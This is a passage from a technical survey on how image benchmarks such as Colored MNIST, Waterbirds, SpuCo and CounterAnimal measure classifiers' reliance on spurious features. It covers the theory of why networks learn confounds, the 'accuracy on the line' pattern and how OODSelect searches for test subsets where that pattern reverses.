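Colored MNIST flips a quarter of its labels, so a clear "3" is grouped with the digits 5 to 9 a quarter of the time. No human annotator would make that error so often. The flipped labels make color a more accurate predictor than digit shape in the training data, and the benchmark penalizes standard training for learning the most accurate rule. If the intended feature determines the label in practice, as a bird's body does, a failure on Colored MNIST is weak evidence of how the same training method would behave.

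Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, call the correlation in Colored MNIST contrived. They cite Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's finding that most of the gains of specialized methods on that benchmark vanish when researchers don't use the test environment to choose the settings. They then built a similar correlation into intensive care records by adding a randomly corrupted copy of the label as a feature. The copy was wrong in 90% of the test cases and in a smaller share of the training cases, which they varied. Across their clinical shifts, specialized methods did slightly better than standard training, and only when the spurious correlation was strong. On real chest X-rays from several sites, with nothing added, the methods had no consistent advantage.

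Arjovsky and colleagues anticipate part of the objection in the dialogue that closes their paper. When several annotators label images by looking at them and check each other's work, the image nearly determines the label, and standard training has a good chance of success. But when the label comes from outside the image, such as an X-ray labelled with the result of a biopsy on the same patient, the image may leave real doubt about the tumour. Label noise is a reasonable way to simulate that doubt, which a marker that reveals the hospital can reduce.

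So the noise suits a benchmark for diagnosis or forecasting better than one for recognizing animals. The application should also determine the noise rate. At 25%, shape predicts the label less well than colour. To test whether models use a confound that is merely helpful, a designer should choose a rate below the point where shape and colour predict the label equally well.

### Why networks use a confound they don't need

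Removing the noise from Colored MNIST does not make it harmless, though it would if trained networks behaved like ideal predictors. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports on a version with five classes of two digits each and five colours, where the digit determines the class. As the correlation between colour and class grew stronger, the worst-group accuracy of a small convolutional network after standard training fell from 94.5% to zero.

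Nagarajan and colleagues tried to explain such failures on tasks that should be easy. They define an easy task as one where the intended feature predicts the label perfectly and has the same distribution in training and testing. The confound takes only two values, is independent of the intended feature within each class, and occupies its own part of the input, so that the model can separate the two. The simplest such task has four points, one for each combination of class and background. They fitted a max-margin classifier, the straight boundary that keeps the largest distance from the nearest training points, and it ignored the background. When they trained the same kind of classifier on real digits with an added colour value, its accuracy on digits with reversed colours fell steadily as the correlation between colour and label in training rose. They attribute the different results to two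 differences in the data.

The first, called a geometric skew, comes from the variety of real images. Some camels are harder to recognize than others. A large majority group contains more hard images than a small minority group, so its hardest image is usually harder than the minority's. Separating all the images by the intended feature therefore takes larger weights than separating the minority alone. The max-margin classifier uses the smallest weights that separate all the images.

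In an invented example, a classifier scores each image as w_C × c + w_A × a, where c measures how camel-like the body is and a is +1 on sand and −1 on snow. Every camel must score at least 1. The hardest camel on sand has c = 1, and the hardest camel on snow has c = 3. The bears mirror them with opposite signs. Using the body alone, with w_C = 1 and w_A = 0, meets the requirement. But w_C = w_A = 0.5 also meets it, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and it lowers the sum of the squared weights from 1 to 0.5. A classifier that minimizes this sum therefore gives the background as much weight as the body. If a camel with c = 1 appears on snow at test time, its score is zero, exactly on the boundary.

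Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version for linear classifiers. Let r be the size of the weights needed to separate the minority group by the intended feature alone, divided by the size needed for all the images. Leaving out small correction terms, and with the confound coded as ±1, the weight on the confound satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_A ≤ 1/r − 1

If the minority group is as hard to separate as the whole set, r is 1 and the confound gets no positive weight. If r is 0.01, the confound gets a weight of at least 0.8. Reversing the confound then lowers an image's score by at least 1.6, which is more than the margin of 1 that training guarantees.

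The second mechanism, a statistical skew, affects even the four-point task, because gradient descent stops before it reaches the max-margin solution. At the start every example pulls on the weights equally. If the background matches the class in a share p of the examples, the net pull on the background weight is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, compared with 1 for the intended feature. At p = 0.95, the background starts with 90% of the weight of the intended feature. Later updates reduce this share, but they shrink as the loss falls. With exponential loss and weights that start at zero, the ratio of the two weights after training time t is

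w_A / w_C = [ln(1 + 2pt) − ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)] / [ln(1 + 2pt) + ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

For p = 0.95, the ratio falls from 0.37 at t = 100 to 0.18 at t = 10,000 and 0.11 at t = 1,000,000. These ratios are too small to cause an error on the four points, but they can cause errors when a test image has a weaker intended feature or a stronger confound than the training images had.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, the researchers made two copies of every image, one with the confound matching the class and one with it reversed. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the reversed ones ten to one. Duplicates add no harder images, so the geometry stays the same. Networks trained on the skewed set were more vulnerable to changes in the confound than networks trained on the balanced set, on two-class MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

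*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a related explanation. Once the network has used colour to bring the loss on most training images close to zero, those images contribute little to learning the shape. The paper compares standard training with a method that limits this effect, using coloured digits whose colours are reversed at test time. With the digits erased and only the reversed colour left, both networks scored 9.4%, so both had learned the colour. With the digits visible, standard training scored 23.9% and the other method 67.2%. A probe showing that a network has learned the confound therefore doesn't establish how much the confound determines its answers.

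Label noise adds to the effects of these mechanisms. In *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024), it raised the error of standard training much more on the minority group than on the majority group, while a larger training set lowered the error on both. With clean labels, the solution using the spurious feature needed larger weights than the one using the intended feature. As noise increased, the spurious solution tended to need smaller weights, and the classifier relied more on the spurious feature.

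Nagarajan and colleagues also prove the converse for linear models, that on easy tasks without either skew, these models don't rely on the confound. For deep networks they offer experiments instead of a proof, and they expect other causes of failure. In one experiment, they tinted most images of cats and dogs blue and a minority green, with no link between tint and label. A network still lost at least 20 points of accuracy when every test image was green. They trace this drop to a less visible correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels. Accuracy can therefore drop even when I(Y;A) is zero for the designers' attribute.

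If I(Y;A|C) > 0, an ideal predictor will use the confound, but a network may use it even when I(Y;A|C) = 0. On Waterbirds, I(Y;A|C) would be zero if not for wrong labels and unrecognizable birds, yet the ResNet50 of 2019 misclassified 40% of the waterbirds on land. Only an experiment can show whether a given network uses the confound on a given task, so Bell and colleagues use a statistic, K, to estimate the confound's effect for finished benchmarks.

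### Varying how easy the confound is to read

The two-weight example also predicts that the classifier will rely on the body when the confound is faint. If a is ±0.1 instead of ±1, the smallest adequate weights are w_C = 0.99 and w_A = 0.10, and the background contributes only 0.01 to the score. The correlation is the same, but a weak signal needs a large weight to have much effect.

Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, tested this on SpuCoMNIST, part of their SpuCo benchmark package. It has five classes of two digits each, and 99.5% of the images in each class have that class's own background colour. They varied the size of the coloured patch and, separately, how widely the coloured pixels could scatter. The scores are for LeNet, a small convolutional network, after standard training.

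| Coloured patch | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| Medium | 66.0% | 89.9% |
| Small | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| Little scatter | 44.6% | 99.8% |
| Medium scatter | 44.3% | 99.8% |
| Much scatter | 86.4% | 95.1% |

I(Y;A) is about 2.27 of a possible 2.32 bits in every row, if the exceptions are spread evenly over the other colours. But worst-group accuracy ranges from zero to 97%. Standard training would look almost fully robust on a benchmark with the small patch and not at all robust on one with the large patch. Because these results depend on the patch size as well as the training method, a designer should report results at several strengths of the confound.

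Making a confound harder to learn can improve one method's results and worsen another's. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2024) introduces SpuCoSun, where the class is the type of scene and the confound is an object added by an image generator. In the fast version, one kind of object accompanies each class, such as a golf ball for recreational scenes. In the slow version, the object varies within the class (a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball), and networks take longer to learn the pattern. Standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 21.9% on the fast version and 29.3% on the slow one. Just Train Twice, which uses a first model's errors to find likely members of the minority groups, did better on the fast version (63.5% against 55.8%). It needs a first model that fails in a recognizable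 way, and an easily learned confound produces one. A benchmark with a single difficulty setting can therefore favour one family of methods over another.

The difficulty of the intended feature matters as much as that of the confound. On Waterbirds, Joshi and colleagues trained a network with group balancing, which shows it equal numbers of images from all four groups. Worst-group accuracy was 88% when the network was pretrained on ImageNet, but 51% when it started from random weights, which is about chance for two classes. None of the other methods did noticeably better from random weights. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the small number of images and the difficulty of telling the birds apart. A low score on Waterbirds from a network without pretraining therefore doesn't show that it relied on the background instead of the bird, because it could hardly have learned to recognize the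 bird with these data.

Wrong labels can also make the remedies less effective. On SpuCoMNIST with the large patch, mislabelling 0.1% of the images lowered the score of group balancing from 76.8% to 64.2% and that of group DRO from 74.8% to 56.9%. A mislabelled image from a majority group usually lands in a minority group of its new class. Since minority images make up only 0.5% of each class, about one in six images in the minority groups would then have the wrong label. Standard training already scored zero without the wrong labels, so its score could not fall.

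### More classes and more groups

Joshi and colleagues also compared five datasets with different numbers of classes and groups. The gap is average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy after standard training, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Classes | Groups | Worst-group accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 4 | 80.1% | 17.7 |
| CelebA (faces) | 2 | 4 | 78.7% | 4.7 |
| UrbanCars | 2 | 8 | 56.8% | 39.6 |
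| SpuCoAnimals | 4 | 8 | 39.0% | 36.8 |
| SpuCoSun | 4 | 16 | 29.3% | 66.7 |

Across all the methods tested, the average gap was at most 5 points with four groups, nearly 10 with eight and 18 with sixteen. UrbanCars and SpuCoAnimals have the same number of groups but different numbers of classes. Methods with better worst-group accuracy had about the same average accuracy as the others on UrbanCars, but clearly lower average accuracy on SpuCoAnimals.

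These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the number of classes. The researchers say a controlled experiment is impossible because changing the number of classes or groups also changes other properties of the data. They also used a network with CLIP pretraining for their own two datasets and one with ImageNet pretraining for the rest. Chance accuracy also differs, at 25% with four classes and 50% with two. The lowest of many scores tends to be low by accident. For example, if the 1,000 test images of UrbanCars are split evenly over eight groups and a model's true accuracy is 80% in each, its worst group will score about 5 points below that on average. The figures are good evidence that results from Waterbirds and CelebA don't carry over to larger tasks, but weak evidence about why.

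### Why a perfect correlation leaves the rule open

If each class of digit has its own colour in training and the labels are clean, "classify by shape" and "classify by colour" fit the data equally well. Colour adds no information about the label once shape is known, so I(Y;A|C) is zero, and I(Y;C|A) is zero because shape adds none once colour is known. If colour matches the class in only 99.5% of the training examples, the colour rule gets the exceptions wrong. I(Y;C|A) is then above zero and the shape rule fits the data better, even if a particular network memorizes the exceptions.

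More images of the same kind don't help, and neither do more environments if the correlation is perfect in all of them. Salaudeen and Koyejo acknowledge that their own method may select the spurious feature instead of the intended one when the spurious feature also predicts the label equally well in every environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes versions of Colored MNIST in which colour is the stable feature and the digit the unstable one. Which feature counts as spurious depends on how the designers generated the environments, and training data with a perfect correlation contains no information about that choice.

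The training procedure then determines how much the classifier relies on the confound. In the bound for linear classifiers, r falls towards zero as the minority group disappears, so the weight on the confound rises to about 1 or more, and reversing the confound is enough to change the answer. The 2026 Waterbirds experiments are consistent with this: removing the last 5% of exceptions lowered the scores of a ResNet50 and a classifier built on CLIP by around 40 points each.

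Exceptions also let the designer check that the task is learnable. On SpuCoMNIST with the large patch, standard training scored zero in the worst group and group balancing scored 76.8% on the same images, so the exceptions contained enough information about the digits, but standard training didn't use it. With a perfect correlation there is no minority group to balance, so the designer has to train a separate model on data without the correlation. A good score from that model shows only that the network can learn the intended feature, because no examples in the original training set separate that feature from the confound.

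## Choosing a test set on which relying on the confound costs accuracy

A model can rely heavily on the confound without losing accuracy if the confound still predicts the right class in most test images. How often the confound must be wrong before relying on it lowers accuracy depends on how accurate a model could be without it.

### The agreement rate at which a shortcut stops paying

Suppose one model uses only the intended feature and is right 80% of the time on any data. Another model always gives the answer that matches the confound, so its accuracy equals the agreement rate, the share of images in which the confound and the label agree.

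| Agreement rate | Intended-feature model | Shortcut model |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (training) | 80% | 95% |
| 85% | 80% | 85% |
| 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 5% | 80% | 5% |

On a test set where the confound agrees with the label in 85% of examples, the shortcut model scores ten points lower than in training but still beats the intended-feature model by five points. A designer who ranked the two by test accuracy would call the shortcut model more robust.

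Most real models use both features. Let q be the accuracy of the intended feature alone and r the agreement rate in the test set. If a model follows the confound on a random share λ of the images and the intended feature on the rest, then

accuracy = λr + (1 − λ)q = q + λ(r − q)

Relying on the confound lowers accuracy only if r, the share of test images on which the confound agrees with the label, is below q, the model's accuracy when it ignores the confound. If the model follows the confound on a fraction λ of the images, its accuracy falls by λ(q − r). With q at 80% and λ at 20%, the model loses 15 points when r is 5% and 6 points when r is 50%. When r is 78%, it loses 0.4 points, which is too little to detect with a few thousand images.

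The threshold therefore depends on the task. On Waterbirds, a ResNet50 trained with group DRO in 2019 reached at least 91% accuracy in every group, so the threshold is around 90%, far above the test set's 50% agreement. But if the intended feature allows only 60% accuracy, relying on the confound still gives higher accuracy on a test set with 70% agreement. A designer needs to estimate q before choosing r, for example by training a model on data without the correlation.

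Lowering r far below 50% increases the penalty for relying on the confound, but a model that always answers against the confound then scores well, reaching 95% at 5% agreement. Standard training would not normally produce such a model, but a researcher who chooses settings by their test scores might. With an even split, following the confound and answering against it both score 50%. Worst-group accuracy avoids the problem at any of these agreement rates because both rules score zero on it.

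### Accuracy on the line

The formula also predicts how scores on two datasets relate across many models. Call the held-out examples from the training distribution familiar data, and the examples from a different distribution shifted data. (Papers usually call them in-distribution and out-of-distribution, or ID and OOD.) If models differ only in λ, their accuracies on the two datasets lie on a straight line with slope

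(r on shifted data − q) / (r on familiar data − q)

If the confound agrees with the label on 95% of the familiar data and q is 80%, the slope is +1/3 when agreement on the shifted data is 85%, −2 when it is 50%, and −5 when it is 5%. One would expect a rising line when relying on the confound raises accuracy on the test set.

Rising lines are common. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found strong correlations between the two accuracies on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs. They define the pattern through the inequality

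|Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) − a · Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy)| ≤ ε for every model

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The sign of a determines whether the line rises or falls, and a small ε means that the models lie close to it. "Accuracy on the line" usually refers to a rising line.

Many researchers took the pattern as evidence that spurious correlations seldom do harm outside artificial tests. A result from domain generalization, which studies models trained on some sources of data ("domains") and tested on another, seemed to support this view. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed with seven datasets and nine algorithms. Carefully tuned standard training achieved state-of-the-art performance on all seven datasets.

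Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue instead that standard training performs best because most of the test sets contain no shift that makes the confound harmful, so using every correlation helps there. They call such a benchmark misspecified. On a well-specified benchmark, a model that uses every correlation in the training data is less accurate on the shifted data than one that uses only the stable features.

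### When a shift reveals reliance on the confound

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features. A 2024 workshop paper by the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states one such condition in words: the spurious correlation must reverse on the shifted data, or its signal-to-noise ratio must fall far enough.

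A small Gaussian model shows how far the confound must shift before relying on it lowers accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The intended feature is y plus noise on both familiar and shifted data. The confound is m·y plus noise, with m = 1 on familiar data. The two noise terms are independent and normal with variance 1. A linear classifier adds the two features with weights cos θ and sin θ, and its accuracy is Φ(cos θ + m sin θ). The classifier ignores the confound at θ = 0° and weights both features equally at θ = 45°, where its accuracy on familiar data is highest.

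| Confound signal m | θ = 0° | θ = 22.5° | θ = 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (familiar data) | 84.1% | 90.4% | 92.1% |
| 0.7 | 84.1% | 88.3% | 88.5% |
| 0.41 | 84.1% | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 82.2% | 76.0% |
| −1 | 84.1% | 70.6% | 50.0% |

The equal-weights classifier is less accurate than the one that ignores the confound when (1 + m)/√2 is less than 1, which means m is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. The correlation has to lose well over half its strength, but it doesn't have to vanish or reverse. Adding noise to the confound has the same effect, but if m stays at 1, the noise variance has to more than triple.

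The table also shows why accuracy on the line disappears. Accuracy on familiar data rises from left to right. At m = 0.7, accuracy on shifted data rises too. At m = 0.41, it rises and then falls back to its starting value, so the classifier that does best on shifted data ranks in the middle on familiar data. For θ evenly spread between 0° and 45°, the correlation between the two Φ⁻¹-transformed accuracies is only about 0.24. When m is zero or negative, each step that raises accuracy on familiar data lowers it on shifted data.

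This argument assumes that models differ in how much weight they give the confound. Models also differ in how well they extract the intended feature, and this can produce a rising line even on a test set where relying on the confound greatly lowers accuracy. Suppose the confound reverses completely (m = −1), and three models extract the intended feature with signal strengths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Each weights the two features to maximize accuracy on familiar data. They score 86.8%, 92.1% and 96.4% on familiar data, and 25.1%, 50.0% and 75.6% on shifted data. Without the confound, they would have scored 69.1%, 84.1% and 93.3% on both. Relying on the confound lowers every model's accuracy on shifted data, but a plot of the three still shows accuracy on the line.

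The absence of accuracy on the line is better evidence about a test set than its presence. A drop in test-set accuracy as in-distribution accuracy rises suggests that relying on something useful in training lowers accuracy on the test set. If both rise together, the test set may have no such effect, or the models in the plot may differ mainly in general quality.

### Which benchmarks fail the check

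Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited the leading datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line, which makes them misspecified by their criterion. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the audit covered datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection built around real-world shifts, such as a change of hospital.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, report correlations for several of these datasets, measured across hundreds or thousands of models each. On the standard test split, the correlation between the two transformed accuracies was

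- 0.98 for CivilComments, where a model decides whether an online comment is toxic,
- 0.89 for Terra Incognita, which tests animal recognition at a camera-trap location missing from training,
- 0.85 for chest X-rays from a hospital system that supplied no training images, and
- 0.81 for PACS, where models that trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons have to classify sketches.

All four fail the check. The few datasets that pass need a large change in the correlation between training and test. Colored MNIST has one by design, since its test domain reverses the colours, but Salaudeen and Koyejo found that even there the penalty for relying on colour depends on which domains are in training. When they added a domain where colour agrees with the label 70% of the time, the baselines' worst-case accuracy stayed far from their median, but the two were much closer when the added domain had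 20% agreement. This is because, with the reversed domain held out, agreement in the other three averages 80% in the first case and 63% in the second. The digit's shape is right 75% of the time, so colour predicts the label better than shape only in the first case.

Designers cannot control how often the confound and the label agree in natural data. For such data, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic. A pandemic changes which patients a hospital scans, and perhaps which machines it uses, so a link between equipment and diagnosis in older records might weaken or reverse. Testing on data from another hospital often leaves such links in place. Stanford HAI recounts an example in which a model used chest tubes as a sign of pneumothorax (collapsed lung), although doctors insert the tubes after diagnosing it. A second hospital also treats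 its patients with chest tubes, so a test set from there could reward the same shortcut, while a test set of untreated patients would not.

The team also advises against averaging results over datasets. If relying on the confound raises accuracy on six of seven datasets and lowers it on one, the average mostly measures how well a method exploits correlations. Averaging within a dataset can have the same effect. Stanford HAI reports that the team found spurious correlations in CivilComments, although out-of-distribution accuracy tracks in-distribution accuracy almost perfectly on its standard test split.

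### Subsets on which the correlation reverses

In the shortcut example, at 85% agreement, models that rely more on the confound gain accuracy on the 85% of images where it agrees with the label and lose accuracy on the other 15%. The gains outweigh the losses, so the overall line rises. The designers could score the 15% separately if they had labelled the confound, but most datasets have no such labels.

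Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed OODSelect to find the hidden examples from the models' behaviour alone. They train up to 4,200 models on each dataset, with architectures from AlexNet to vision transformers, and record which test examples each model classifies correctly. For a chosen subset size S, they look for the S examples on which the models' accuracy has the lowest correlation with their accuracy on familiar data. Trying every subset would be impossible, so they give each example a weight between 0 and 1. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower the correlation, with a penalty if they do not add up to S.

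The researchers learn the selection on 60% of the models, choose its settings on another 20% and compute the reported correlation on the remaining 20%. They treat correlations between −0.3 and 0.3 as weak. The table gives the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The percentages are calculated from the counts.

| Shifted test set | Examples | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
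| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon (tumours), hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (objects) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Only the chest X-rays exceed half, and the researchers warn that the PACS subset may be too small to be informative. The preprint's abstract said that accuracy on the line is "often" an artifact of aggregation. The published version says that it "can be" one, which fits this spread better.

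For comparison, the researchers also drew random subsets and took the examples that the most models got wrong. The correlations for two of the datasets were as follows.

| Subset | OODSelect | Random | Most misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 10,000 | −0.99 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
| Chest X-rays, 50,000 | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Chest X-rays, 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Chest X-rays, 60,000 | −0.02 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
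| CivilComments, 5,000 | −0.98 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| CivilComments, 25,000 | −0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A correlation of −0.99 means that the ranking of the models reverses almost perfectly, but it doesn't show how many points the better models lose.

### Could the selection itself create the effect?

A procedure that searches for a negative correlation will usually find one, so its result needs more scrutiny than a correlation measured on a subset chosen in advance.

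Chance is the easiest explanation to rule out. If the selection had only fitted random errors of particular models, the reversal should have vanished on models not used for selection, but it persisted. Those models often shared an architecture with the ones used for selection, so the researchers also repeated the test with no architecture family in both groups, for example with ResNets in one and vision transformers in the other. The correlation on the chest X-rays became weaker but stayed negative.

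Held-out models are still tested on the same examples, though, and weak models can do better on an example for reasons unrelated to a confound, such as a wrong label. In a two-class task, a model that is right on 90% of correctly labelled images scores about 10% on mislabelled ones, while a model that is right on 70% scores about 30%. Accuracy on a subset of mislabelled images is therefore perfectly inversely correlated with accuracy on correctly labelled ones, including for held-out models.

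Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues argue against this kind of explanation because the examples that models misclassify most often have correlations near zero. This control is weaker than it looks. On CivilComments, its correlation is exactly 0.00 at every size up to 5,000 examples, then jumps to 0.95 at 7,500. The zeros probably come from comments that every model gets wrong. If so, accuracy doesn't vary between models and can't correlate with anything. On the chest X-rays, the control's own correlation is negative between 2,500 and 15,000 examples, reaching −0.44.

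Two other facts are stronger evidence against wrong labels. If label errors are equally likely in both classes, the line slopes downward only when more than half the labels in the subset are wrong. For the largest chest X-ray subset, that would be over 27,500 images, or 38% of the whole test set. And when the researchers ran vision-language models on the selected subsets without training them on the benchmark, the correlations were strongly positive, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon. Mislabelled images should have reversed the ranking of these models too. The reversal seems to depend on training the models on the benchmark's data, as it would if they had learned a correlation from that data.

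Of the selected X-rays, 39% have the label "no finding", against 38% of the full set, so the selection did not work by picking one class. Picking one class could also produce a reversal if the models lean towards one answer. If the models that do best on familiar data predict "finding" more often, they lose accuracy on X-rays without a finding, and on a subset of such X-rays, accuracy would fall as accuracy on familiar data rose.

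The size of the subsets is harder to interpret. In the shortcut example, the line falls on any subset with an agreement rate below 80%. If a test set has 100 images and 85% agreement, the confound misleads on 15 of them. A subset of those 15 and 60 of the others has an agreement rate of exactly 80%, so the line falls if slightly fewer of the others are included. OODSelect could therefore select a reversed subset of nearly 75% of the test set, even though the confound misleads on only 15% of it. In the familiar data, where the confound misleads on 5%, it could select a reversed subset of nearly 25%. So the 77% for chest X-rays is not the share of patients for whom better models do worse. Running the same selection on held-out X-rays from the training hospitals would provide a useful baseline.

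The evidence that the examples in each subset share a meaningful feature is weak. Subsets of different sizes overlap more than expected by chance, which shows that the procedure is consistent but not that the examples have a common feature. In the X-rays, the condition recorded as "Pleural Other" was somewhat more common in the selected subset (68%) than in the full set (61%), and the proportions by sex, race and support devices also shifted. When the researchers used language and vision-language models to describe what set the selected images apart, the description for PACS included "extreme weather conditions", although the test images are sketches. The researchers acknowledge that this approach gave inconsistent results.

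OODSelect is good evidence that models with higher in-distribution accuracy can also have higher accuracy on a whole out-of-distribution test set, even when they have learned a correlation that lowers their accuracy on part of it. It doesn't identify the confound, so a designer still has to examine the selected examples, propose a feature and vary it directly, as Waterbirds does with backgrounds.

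### How the choice of models can hide a falling line

The Gaussian example suggests that the check's result depends on which models are plotted. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) had already found this on Camelyon in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten DenseNet-121 networks that differed only in the random seed of their pretraining. They retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten new seeds and one to ten epochs (passes through the data), which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every pretrained network, further training raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it at the new hospital.

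They then plotted only the classifiers trained for ten epochs, with all ten networks together. The falling pattern was replaced by a vertical band, because the classifiers had similar accuracy on familiar data but very different accuracy at the new hospital. Differences between the pretrained networks had hidden the trade-off within each one. Earlier studies had typically compared finished models of many architectures, which Teney and colleagues argue is why those studies missed inverse correlations.

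To cover a wider range of behaviour, they also trained sets of 24 classifiers with an extra loss that pushes each classifier to use different features, and the downward trend became much clearer. These classifiers are less like the ones practitioners would deploy, but they are useful for judging a test set because they vary widely in how much they use the confound.

The team found inverse correlations on four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds and a collection of paper abstracts from different periods. For Waterbirds, they plotted worst-group accuracy against accuracy on familiar data. They describe the test split as reversing the training correlation, but it is evenly split, and the penalty for relying on the confound comes from the worst-group score.

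These results are compatible with those of Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues. The later study found that accuracy under the shift rose with accuracy on familiar data across 944 models of many kinds on Camelyon, while Teney and colleagues found that it fell within a single pretrained network. To learn whether relying on the confound lowers accuracy on a test set, a designer should therefore hold the architecture and pretraining fixed and vary something that changes this reliance, such as training time or the balance of groups. If accuracy under the shift falls as accuracy on familiar data rises, a researcher who selects models by their accuracy on familiar data will discard the ones that do best under the shift.

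A shift can also be too severe to be informative. Teney and colleagues reproduce a plot from Wenzel and colleagues in which networks trained on infographics classify quick line drawings. Every network does badly, whatever its accuracy on familiar data. This lack of correlation doesn't separate models that use the confound from models that don't. Before trusting a flat or falling line between familiar and shifted accuracy, a designer should check that at least one model can do the task on the shifted data.

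### Test sets that CLIP may already have seen

All of this assumes that the test data are new to the model. Sketches and cartoons are hardly a shift for CLIP, which learned from images and captions collected across the web. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild*, found that the domains within each standard benchmark are close together on a measure of unfamiliarity, and that CLIP classifies them well without further training. They conclude that these benchmarks are too easy for CLIP-like models, possibly because the pretraining data included them.

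As a harder test, they fine-tuned a CLIP model (ViT-B/32) on ImageNet and ran it on 33 other datasets, scoring each for its distance from ImageNet. The score averages how unfamiliar the images are and how unfamiliar the class names are. Accuracy fell as distance rose (correlation −0.756). The correlation was −0.608 for the class names alone and only −0.099 for the images alone. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from unfamiliar classes, which is a different problem from a misleading confound.

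They also tried to make CLIP forget DomainNet, a benchmark of objects in six visual styles. While continuing to train the model on ordinary captioned images, they pushed its encoder to make DomainNet pictures indistinguishable from random noise. The resulting model's accuracy was 53.0% on clip art and 45.5% on sketches, compared with 67.0% and 57.2% for a model given only the ordinary training. It was also 3.2 points lower on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on average across the 33 datasets. The larger drops on DomainNet are consistent with CLIP having depended on earlier exposure to such images. But training a model to confuse sketches with noise may hurt its accuracy more than never showing it a sketch, so the drops probably overstate the benefit of exposure.

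Prior exposure could also explain the positive correlations that vision-language models showed on the OODSelect subsets. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues caution against treating these correlations as a sign of robustness. Either the familiar and the shifted data are both new to these models, or the pretraining data contained both. As in any zero-shot test, the models learned their correlations from pretraining data that the test's designer does not control.

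Training from scratch would restore control, but Yu and colleagues (2024) note in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that PACS, VLCS and most other common datasets are too small for it. They recommend starting from networks pretrained without labels, which leak less information about the test data, and testing each model on several domains instead of one. To test for reliance on a confound, the domains should also differ in how often the confound agrees with the label. If the domains are otherwise equally difficult, a model that relies on the confound loses accuracy as agreement falls, while a model that ignores it scores about the same on all of them.

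## Keeping unintended differences out of image groups

Waterbirds can isolate the effect of the background because its designers pasted the same cut-out birds onto land and water. In natural photographs, other features can change with the background. A pelican against the sky is flying, and a pelican on water is usually sitting, so a designer who sorts pelican photographs by background also sorts them by posture, distance and camera angle. If flying pelicans are harder to recognize, accuracy will be lower on sky photographs than on water photographs, even for a model that doesn't use the background.

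CounterAnimal, a collection of animal photographs made to test whether CLIP relies on backgrounds, has unintended differences between its image groups. Two later studies tried to measure how much of the accuracy gap between the groups comes from the background.

### How CounterAnimal selects its photographs

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that existing robustness tests are poorly suited to CLIP. Most are variants of ImageNet that target the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained models, and CLIP may have seen their images in pretraining. The team built CounterAnimal in four steps.

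1. **Collection.** They searched iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations, for animals among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and took the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each.
2. **Cleaning.** By hand, they removed photographs with the wrong animal, damaged pixels or more than one class of object, and those where the animal was largely hidden or didn't fill most of the frame.
3. **Background labelling.** They gave each photograph one of 14 background labels, such as water, snow, grass, sky, tree or human (a beetle on someone's hand, for example), and left out photographs that were hard to label.
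4. **Selection.** They ran one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on the LAION-400M collection of captioned web images, with all 1,000 ImageNet names as the label set. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the animal's "easy" group and the one with the lowest became its "hard" group.

This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model used for selection recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. Its average accuracy across the animals was 67.1% on the easy groups and 37.0% on the hard ones, a drop of 30.2 points.

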